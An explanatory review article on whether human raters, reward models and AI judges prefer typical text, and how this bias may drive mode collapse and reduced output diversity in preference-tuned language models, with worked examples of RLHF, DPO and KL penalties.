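# Typicality bias in human preference data and training objectives that restore output diversity

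## What do preference tuning, typical text and output diversity mean?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. Since the draws are random, two answers to the same question can differ. Models that developers have tuned on human preferences vary much less than one would expect on open questions, which have many acceptable answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a joke about coffee five times and each time gets the same one, about coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. In milder cases from the paper, three stories about a bear all open with an old bear ambling through the mist or the forest, and a request for the name of a US state keeps bringing up California and Texas.

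When a model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones, researchers call it mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most probable outcome. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues argue that mode collapse happens partly because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the ratings are and how they change a model's probabilities.

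### Base models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before anyone tunes it to act as an assistant. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, software draws a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens more, and higher values make the probabilities more equal.

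A base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Some of the variety in a base model's output is therefore unwanted in an answer, and tuning is partly meant to remove it.

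### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Its classic form comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT in three steps with the help of 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the model learned from a set of about 13,000 prompts. In SFT the model still learns to predict the next token, but from answers of the kind the developer wants instead of text from the open web.

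Comparing answers is easier than writing a good one, so in the second step the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Preference data consists of such rankings, or of pairs of answers with a record of which one the rater judged better. It doesn't record how good each answer was, so a good joke that lost to a slightly better one is marked as rejected, just as nonsense would be.

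A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose joke A scores 2 and joke B scores 1. The probability that a rater picks A is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In the second case, the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

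This procedure doesn't restrict the reward model to the qualities that raters were supposed to judge, so any trait that is more common in winning answers can earn a higher score. For example, Lambert notes that raters tend to favour longer answers, and that tuned models grew so wordy that some automatic evaluations now correct for length. If typicality bias exists, it would affect the reward model in the same way.

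### Reward minus a penalty

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Optimizing for a reward model's score without any constraint goes wrong, because the model only approximates what people want. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus repeats an anecdote from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, about a language model that the team had accidentally over-optimized for positive sentiment. Every story it began ended up describing a wedding party.

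The standard brake is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. In words, training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the reference model. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

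The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the tuned model's own answers of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. For example, a reference model might produce two coffee jokes, each half the time. A tuned model with the same split has a KL of 0. One with a 90/10 split has a KL of 0.37, and one that always produces the same joke has a KL of 0.69. With β at 0.05, the penalty for always producing the same joke is 0.035 points of reward. If one joke scores 2 and the other 1, always producing the higher-scoring joke raises the average reward by 0.5 points, which is much more than the penalty.

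Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. Tuned models have still collapsed when trained with this penalty.

The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which many developers now use in place of a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

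$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

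$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model have the same optimum, so a bias in the preference data can reach the model through either method.

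Preference tuning is now one of several training stages, and output diversity can fall at any of them. The open recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses SFT, preference tuning and then further reinforcement learning, which now relies heavily on rewards a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs. The SFT set is more than a hundred times the size of InstructGPT's. The rater is often no longer a person. For the ordinary chat version, some of the preference pairs came from a GPT model acting as judge.

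### Typicality

Typicality is how probable a text is under a base model, usually its average log-probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a base model, at some point in a text, gives the token "black" a probability of 0.2, and after "black" gives "coffee" a probability of 0.5. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.61 and −0.69, and their average, −1.15, is the typicality of "black coffee". For "purple coffee", with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05, the logarithms are −6.91 and −3.00, and the typicality is −4.95. Values closer to zero mean more typical text.

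Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total. Adding a third token of probability 0.5 to "black coffee" lowers the total from −2.30 to −3.00 but raises the average from −1.15 to −1.00. Zhang and colleagues use the total in their equation for the reward and the per-token average in their test on rating data.

The measure depends on the base model and the preceding text. It does not reflect quality, so a cliché and a plain correct sentence can score alike. If the reference model has already been through SFT, it assigns different probabilities from the base model, so "typical" and "likely under the reference model" are at best similar in meaning.

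### Variety, similarity, novelty and quality

Typicality describes a single text, while output diversity describes a set of texts, so a model that rotates through five stock coffee jokes produces varied outputs that are each typical. The abstract of *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, distinguishes diversity in next-token prediction from diversity among finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. The two can differ, for example, when many words are likely at each step of a joke but the model still reaches the same punchline.

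Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, make another distinction for models that stand in for groups of people in surveys, between variation across simulated people and variation in one person's answers. They had each model play 150 people and asked every simulated person twice which colour goes with a given word. If one person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different people, the group is in effect a single respondent answering many times. None of the ten models matched the diversity of the human groups, and the preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that tuning. In four of the five pairs, the tuning used AI feedback, so any loss of diversity in those models did not come directly from human raters.

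Similarity between models is separate from diversity within one model. Two assistants could each repeat a single joke without resembling each other, if the jokes were different. Two assistants could also share the same wide repertoire of jokes, so a user would gain little by asking both. Counting how often one model repeats itself therefore doesn't measure how similar it is to another.

Novelty compares an answer with what already exists or with what others would say. Ten different jokes from an old joke book are diverse but not novel. A model that answered every request with the same original poem would have no output diversity, even though the poem was novel the first time.

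Quality is independent of all these and is the easiest to lose when pursuing the others. Random letters, for example, are varied and novel but not good. When Janus raised the temperature of one tuned model to 1.9, the answers stayed close to the same stock reply at first and soon became incoherent. A change in output diversity therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better or worse unless someone has also checked the quality of its answers.

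### Early history

In a November 2022 post, Janus named the phenomenon in language models "mode collapse", a term borrowed from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model with a similar fault. When asked "are bugs real?", OpenAI's text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, while the base model davinci gave varied replies. When asked for a random number up to 100, the tuned model gave one number far more often than others, often 97. Its ranking of the numbers bore no visible relation to the base model's, which is hard to explain if tuning only exaggerates what was already likely. Janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but later corrected the post because text-davinci-002 had not been trained that way, though OpenAI said it had used the same human feedback data with a slightly different method. Kirk, Mediratta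 and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, once after SFT and once after reinforcement learning on preferences. The second set was much less diverse in wording and in meaning. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Neither did first tests on general instructions, where the researchers suspected that their measures handle long answers poorly. Raising the KL penalty reduced diversity further instead of restoring it. Researchers have since repeated both kinds of observation on newer models, as later sections describe.

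## Do human raters prefer typical text?

If raters have the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues propose, the more familiar of two equally good coffee jokes tends to win. Zhang and colleagues write the bias as an extra term in the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,\ell + \epsilon$$

The first term is the real merit of the answer. In the second, ℓ is the answer's log-probability under a base model and α is the typicality weight. The third is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is zero, typicality as such makes no difference to raters. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the noise cancels, and the Bradley-Terry model gives

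$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\, \Delta \ell)$$

where $\Delta r_{\text{true}}$ is the gap in merit between A and B, and $\Delta \ell$ is the gap in log-probability. For a pair of equal merit, any remaining preference for the more probable answer reveals α. The hard part is finding pairs of equal merit.

### The psychology behind the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues rest the hypothesis on four ideas from psychology, the best known of which is the mere-exposure effect. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude to it. In experiments, how often people saw a nonsense word or symbol affected how pleasant they thought its meaning was. Zajonc also used word counts showing that words with pleasant connotations occur more often. The word counts are closer to typicality, because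 a base model also learns from how often words occur. But they are weaker evidence for the effect, since people may write more about things they already like.

Processing fluency is a common explanation of the effect. As *When twice is better than once* describes it, people process something more easily the second time, the ease feels like familiarity, and they judge familiar things to be good. In that study, liking rose only when other items came between the two showings, possibly because people weren't surprised by how easily they processed an immediate repeat. A rater who recognises an old joke might similarly discount how easy it is to process.

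Fluency can also matter without repetition. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports an experiment with 24 participants, who preferred easily processed portraits to more demanding ones. A second showing made no difference. This is closer to a rater's situation, since raters usually haven't seen the exact answer before.

However, Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves that found an inverted U, in which liking rises with exposure, peaks and then declines. People who rate model answers for a living may have seen some stock phrases so often that they now like them less.

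The third idea, the availability heuristic, is mainly about belief. People judge something to be more common or more likely when examples come to mind easily. Explaining why they would also like it more takes a further step.

The fourth, schema congruity, fits the hypothesis worst. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the claim that people accept information less critically when it matches their existing mental models. One of the two works they cite for this, *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), reports three experiments on new products that supported a different prediction, that people rate a moderately unusual product above both a typical one and a very strange one. *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation* (Peracchio and Tybout, 1996) later found this pattern only among consumers who knew little about the product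 category. How well a product fit the category made no difference to knowledgeable consumers' ratings.

The psychology research makes some typicality bias plausible, but much of it suggests that people most like things that are moderately novel, whereas the reward equation always gives the largest bonus to the most typical answer. Products, portraits and nonsense words are also very different from paragraphs of chatbot text, so the claim that raters prefer typical text needs evidence from ratings of chatbot text.

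### The HelpSteer regression

The main test uses NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). One 43-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Around 200 contractors in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, scoring each answer on its own rather than comparing it with another. Because one model wrote all the answers, differences in style between models can't explain the result.

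Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct. They used correctness as a stand-in for true merit and counted the answer rated more helpful as the winner. They then computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model and fitted a logistic regression to see how well the difference in log-probability predicted the winner.

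The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Both estimates differ significantly from zero (p < 10⁻¹⁴). With a typicality gap of one standard deviation, the more typical answer was 1.42 times as likely to win as to lose under Llama and 1.47 times under GLM.

Turning a coefficient into a win probability shows the size of the effect. The reported Llama figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). With that gap, the tokens of the more typical answer are on average about 1.9 times as probable as those of its rival. Its chance of winning is then

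$$\sigma(0.57 \times 0.62) = \sigma(0.35) \approx 0.59$$

A rater with no typicality bias would choose the more typical answer half the time, so typicality adds about 9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues give a larger figure, 17 to 19 points, because they compare how often raters choose an answer when it is one standard deviation less typical than its rival and when it is one standard deviation more typical. For Llama, those rates are 41% and 59%. The news site The Decoder reported that raters "almost always" picked the more typical answer, but these numbers don't support that.

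In a second version of the analysis, Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness. The coefficients fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83 because answers in the full set differ about twice as much in typicality.

These coefficients apply to the per-token average, but the reward equation uses the total, so anyone reusing them has to convert them. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total, so using 0.57 in the equation would overstate the measured bias a hundredfold.

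### Is the typical answer simply better?

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since one may be clumsy, wander off the point or ignore part of the request. Such faults also tend to make text less probable, so a rater who marks them down will look biased towards typical text. Coherence is the most obvious possible confounder, as its correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer is 0.63. Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, later measured their own models' coherence automatically using perplexity under a base model, which is the average log-probability per token in another form. They therefore treated high probability under a base model as a sign of quality, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat raters' preference for it as bias.

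The other ratings in HelpSteer suggest that this problem may be smaller than it sounds. Correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for about 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0%. The contractors' coherence ratings therefore add very little once correctness is known, and they probably can't explain all of α. However, five-point ratings are coarse, and none of the four attributes directly covers whether an answer did what the prompt asked. Zhang and colleagues report results that control only for correctness, but adding the other three ratings to the regression would be an easy check.

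The correctness ratings are also unreliable. Each HelpSteer answer had a single annotator, so two answers with the same score may well differ in how correct they are. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) also found in its experiments that an assertive style strongly biases people's judgements of factual accuracy. If typical answers are more often correct, as seems likely on many tasks, errors in the matching would leave some of the effect of correctness in the estimate of α.

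HelpSteer's prompts also make it an awkward dataset for testing a theory about jokes and stories. They include some brainstorming and text generation, but Wang and colleagues deliberately collected many prompts for summarising, rewriting, classifying and extracting information from a supplied text. The average prompt is about 2,500 characters long and the average answer about 500. A base model can easily predict a summary that keeps close to its source, because the source is in the prompt. A rater may prefer that summary because it is faithful, not because its wording is typical.

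### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler test on four preference datasets, with five base models. They drew 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. If preference and typicality were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 4B |
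|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR | People | 54.2% | 56.4% | 52.4% | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58.0% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 59.0% |
| Skywork Preference | Hybrid | 58.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 61.7% |

The paper's text gives the excess over chance as 4 to 12 percentage points, but the bars in its figure range from 1.6 to 11.7. Two of the 20 results fall below the stated range, both on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. With 2,500 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest result, 51.6%, is compatible with no bias. The other 19 are above chance.

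Only two of the table's four datasets, TL;DR and HelpSteer2, consist of human ratings. TL;DR averages 53.8% across the five models, and HelpSteer2 averages 58.6%. The other two datasets can't show what people prefer, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Skywork mixes sources.

The stronger human result comes from the HelpSteer2 dataset, but this test didn't match answers on correctness. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in that dataset. *When are likely answers right?*, a study of several models and benchmarks, found that more probable answers are often more correct, though this depends on the task, the model and how the answers were generated. Raters who cared only about correctness could therefore choose the more probable answer more than half the time.

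Zhang and colleagues used this simpler count because most of the datasets lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 has both, and at least three annotators rated each of its answers, compared with one in HelpSteer. The answers in HelpSteer2 also come from several models and, in about 6% of cases, from people. Repeating the matched regression on HelpSteer2 would be a better test than either test in the paper.

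### Length and formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined almost 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Voters also leaned towards bold text, lists and exclamation marks. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest length bias in its human preference data.

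This could inflate or hide a typicality bias, depending on how one measures probability. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a negative correlation between length and total log-probability on every task it examined, close to −1 on one. The average log-probability per token can instead rise with length, because later tokens are easier to predict from the longer context before them. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found such a rise when a Qwen3 4B base model scored worked solutions from four other models.

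If raters prefer longer answers, a test that uses totals would understate the typicality bias, because that preference would look like a preference for atypical answers. A test that uses averages would tend to overstate the bias. The description of the four-dataset test mentions only a higher "likelihood", which could be a total or an average. The HelpSteer regression uses averages and does not control for length.

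Length probably doesn't explain the whole result. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.20 in HelpSteer but only 0.08 in HelpSteer2, and HelpSteer2 still gave 56% to 61% in the simpler test. But those correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they are only a rough guide to how length and helpfulness are related within a pair.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, encountered a related problem when they measured the predictability of short stories. When a story is scored without its prompt, the model gives its first tokens low probability because there is little context to indicate what the text is about. A very short story has few later tokens to offset these, so it looks unusual merely because it is short. One "story" that consisted of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, against an average of about 2 for ordinary base-model stories scored with their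 prompts. They fixed the problem by including the prompt, and added a term for length when they analysed preferences.

### Creative text and expert readers

No independent study appears to have replicated the HelpSteer result with human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest, but they used language models as judges. Evidence on how people rate creative text is indirect and mixed.

The volunteer-built Open Assistant dataset has separate ratings for quality, creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues calculated correlations of 0.34 between quality and creativity and −0.10 between quality and humour. The first figure is some evidence against a general dislike of the unusual, although volunteers who liked an answer may have rated it higher on both scales. Rated creativity also differs from low probability under a base model, so a rater could value creativity and still prefer the more typical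 of two equally creative answers.

Even expert readers may prefer smooth text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language processing researchers to rate passages from papers in their field and versions polished by GPT-3.5. Overall, they found the polished versions clearer and more exciting, even though several of their comments on language models were negative. The polished passages had a less varied vocabulary, which fits the typicality hypothesis, but they also had longer and more complex words. The polishing may simply have improved the writing, and the study didn't measure how probable either version was.

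Evidence from art studies on the effect of expertise is mixed. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* found that viewers overall liked works they had seen in an earlier session slightly more than new ones, with average ratings of 3.4 and 3.2. Of the three groups, only viewers with some training showed a reliable difference, and only for portraits; untrained viewers and experts did not. In the portrait experiment described earlier, expertise had no significant effect. These results don't support a firm prediction about whether professional writers would rate model answers differently from the contractors who usually rate them.

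### An experiment that would isolate the bias

The obvious test is to show people pairs of answers that match in quality, length and format but differ in probability. Such pairs are hard to build. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried with stories and failed, because the methods that made stories less predictable also broke some of them. The test is also circular, because someone has to judge that the two texts are equally good, and if people have a typicality bias, those judges have it too.

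Work on length bias has faced a similar problem. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was almost always the better one by design, so the researchers regenerated outputs to reverse the difference in length. They modelled the share of raters who chose the better output as 0.5 + Q + L before the reversal and 0.5 + Q − L after it, where Q is the effect of quality and L that of length. The two equations can easily be solved for Q and L, but *JudgmentBench* concludes that the result doesn't separate length bias from substance. Longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating an answer can change its quality in other ways. Rewriting an answer to make it less typical would raise the same problem.

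Random exposure would avoid this problem. Researchers could give each rater a different random selection of jokes to read in an unrelated task, then ask everyone to choose between pairs of jokes a few days later. Each joke would be familiar to some raters and new to others, while its wording and quality stayed the same. This would test whether familiarity raises ratings of text, though such brief exposure is much weaker than a lifetime of reading.

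A second experiment could use questions with many equally correct answers. If the prompt asks for the name of a US state, any of the fifty is correct, and a one-word answer has no formatting and little room for clumsiness. If raters still preferred "California" to "Delaware", quality would be a poor explanation. Stories would be harder to test, but researchers could at least compare several levels of probability, from stock phrases to very unusual ones, to check whether preference peaks at moderate novelty, which a straight-line regression can't detect.

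Telling a random half of text raters not to favour typical answers could show whether raters can set the bias aside. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), people who chose which of two images matched a description were told not to favour an image for being more common or prototypical. Records of how people read might also show whether ease of reading drives the preference. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking and found that annotators re-read an answer in roughly half of all trials, most often the one they went on to choose. If ease of reading drives the preference, typical answers should take less time per word on the first pass, before any re-reading.

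All of this could be done on a modest budget. If the true rate were 59%, as the regression suggests for a gap of one standard deviation, about 240 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. If the rate were 52%, near the bottom of the TL;DR results, the same chance of detection would require about 4,900 judgements.

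## Do reward models and AI judges favour typical text too?

People rate only a small part of what a model learns from. Reward models and AI judges (language models that pick the winner of a preference pair) do much of the rating instead. If human raters slightly favour typical text, these models may copy or amplify that bias. They may also have a bias that didn't come from the raters.

The bias can grow even when a reward model copies raters perfectly. When two equally good answers differ by one standard deviation in typicality, raters pick the more typical one about 59% of the time, according to the HelpSteer regression. Developers use reward models to label new pairs for DPO, and the answer with the higher score is always labelled as preferred. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used reward models to score five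 answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Under a rule like that, a reward model that had learned the raters' preference exactly would favour the more typical of two equally good answers every time, instead of 59% of the time.

A reward model can also pick up a bias from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models. The two groups' scores differed on agency (such as achievement) versus communion (such as friendship), a distinction from psychology, and the log-probabilities of the underlying pretrained models differed in the same way. The study is about values, but it is relevant here because typicality is itself a log-probability. A reward model that inherited some of its base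 model's log-probabilities would favour typical text whatever the raters preferred.

### Surface features in reward models

The clearest evidence that reward models enlarge human biases concerns features other than typicality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair carried the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

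On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models and three commercial AI judges chose against the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

The reward models had all been trained on the Skywork preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. They describe these labels as human choices, although Skywork mixes sources. The preference for jargon in the data is weak, about the same as the lowest results for typicality in the previous section, but the reward models still clearly favoured jargon.

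Part of the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 may arise because a score turns a slight preference into a fixed choice, but that can't explain the change of sign. People tended to dislike jargon when they saw it in isolation, whereas the reward models were trained on answers in which jargon appeared alongside other things that raters liked. Typical text also tends to have other merits, such as coherence, so a reward model could make the same mistake and reward typicality itself, though nobody has yet shown that one does.

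Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, came close to measuring whether reward models favour typical text. They scored 4,800 answers with five reward models and computed how probable each answer was under ten language models. To test whether rewards depend on resemblance to one particular model's style, they subtracted from each language model's log-probability the median under the other nine. The remaining correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative. The subtraction removes what makes an answer probable under all the language models, which is roughly what typicality means. Correlating the reward with the subtracted median, for answers to the same prompt, would be an easy first test of typicality bias.

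### AI judges and predictable text

There is direct evidence for AI judges, starting with *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), which builds on the observation that judges overrate their own answers. In 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other one.

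To find out why, they sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity under the judge. Low perplexity means the judge assigns the text high probability. Most judges chose the low-perplexity answer more often, and in four of the six older open models this tendency was stronger than in people who had seen the same pairs. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed it too. For most judges, having written the answer themselves made little difference. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text. They couldn't check this for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't provide the necessary probabilities.

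The study's strength is its comparison with people. If AI judges favoured low-perplexity answers only because those answers were better in ways that people notice, people would favour them just as much. But the analysis doesn't control for length. Perplexity often falls with length, so a judge that scores long answers higher could produce some of the same pattern.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and an AI judge rate 100 human-written short stories and 100 by five language models on 11 qualities, without knowing who wrote them. The human raters saw little difference. They gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a gap well within chance, and rated the AI stories reliably higher only on authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge rated the AI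 stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity and originality, and its average novelty rating was 4.90 for the AI stories and 4.20 for the human stories.

The judge also gave lower ratings on all 11 qualities to stories with higher perplexity under that same judge. The correlation was moderate for novelty and originality, so the judge tended to rate more predictable stories as more novel and original. Human ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, most of all for effectiveness (−0.23). This fits either a mild human bias towards predictable text or the fact that some unpredictable stories are bad. The judge's result is hard to attribute to predictability alone, because AI stories differ from human ones in many other ways and the judge gave them almost identical scores.

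Perplexity explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined pairs of answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which corresponds to about 9% to 16% of the variance. At equal perplexity differences, the judge still tended to prefer English over Chinese.

### Following a judge through training

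None of these studies can show whether post-training causes this preference, because each examines finished models. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, using four checkpoints of OLMo-2 and three of Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote very short stories for ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

As base models can't follow instructions reliably, the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They showed the model two stories followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They repeated this with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the results. Then they fitted

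$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story x, $s$ is a story's surprise (typicality with the sign reversed, in nats per token) and $L$ is its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the more predictable story.

As expected, the models wrote more predictable stories after training. Under the other family's base model, stories by trained OLMo-2 checkpoints had 7.0% to 9.2% lower surprisal per token than those by the OLMo-2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%, and almost all of it occurred during SFT.

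They hardly changed as judges. The first column of figures gives $b$. The other two give how often the judge preferred a story to the same words in random order, as a check of its competence.

| Judge | Slope $b$, asked which is "better" | Chose the intact story, asked "better" | Chose the intact story, asked "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
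| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

OLMo-2's slope rose by 0.012 from the base model to the final one. Its average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so the probability of choosing the more predictable story rose by about half a percentage point. The estimated rise was less than one point for every trained judge. With only ten prompts the uncertainty is large, and the 95% upper bound on the rise is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs with the widest gaps. OLMo-2's base judge favoured predictable stories by only about 2.5 points, so the data can't rule out that training doubled this preference.

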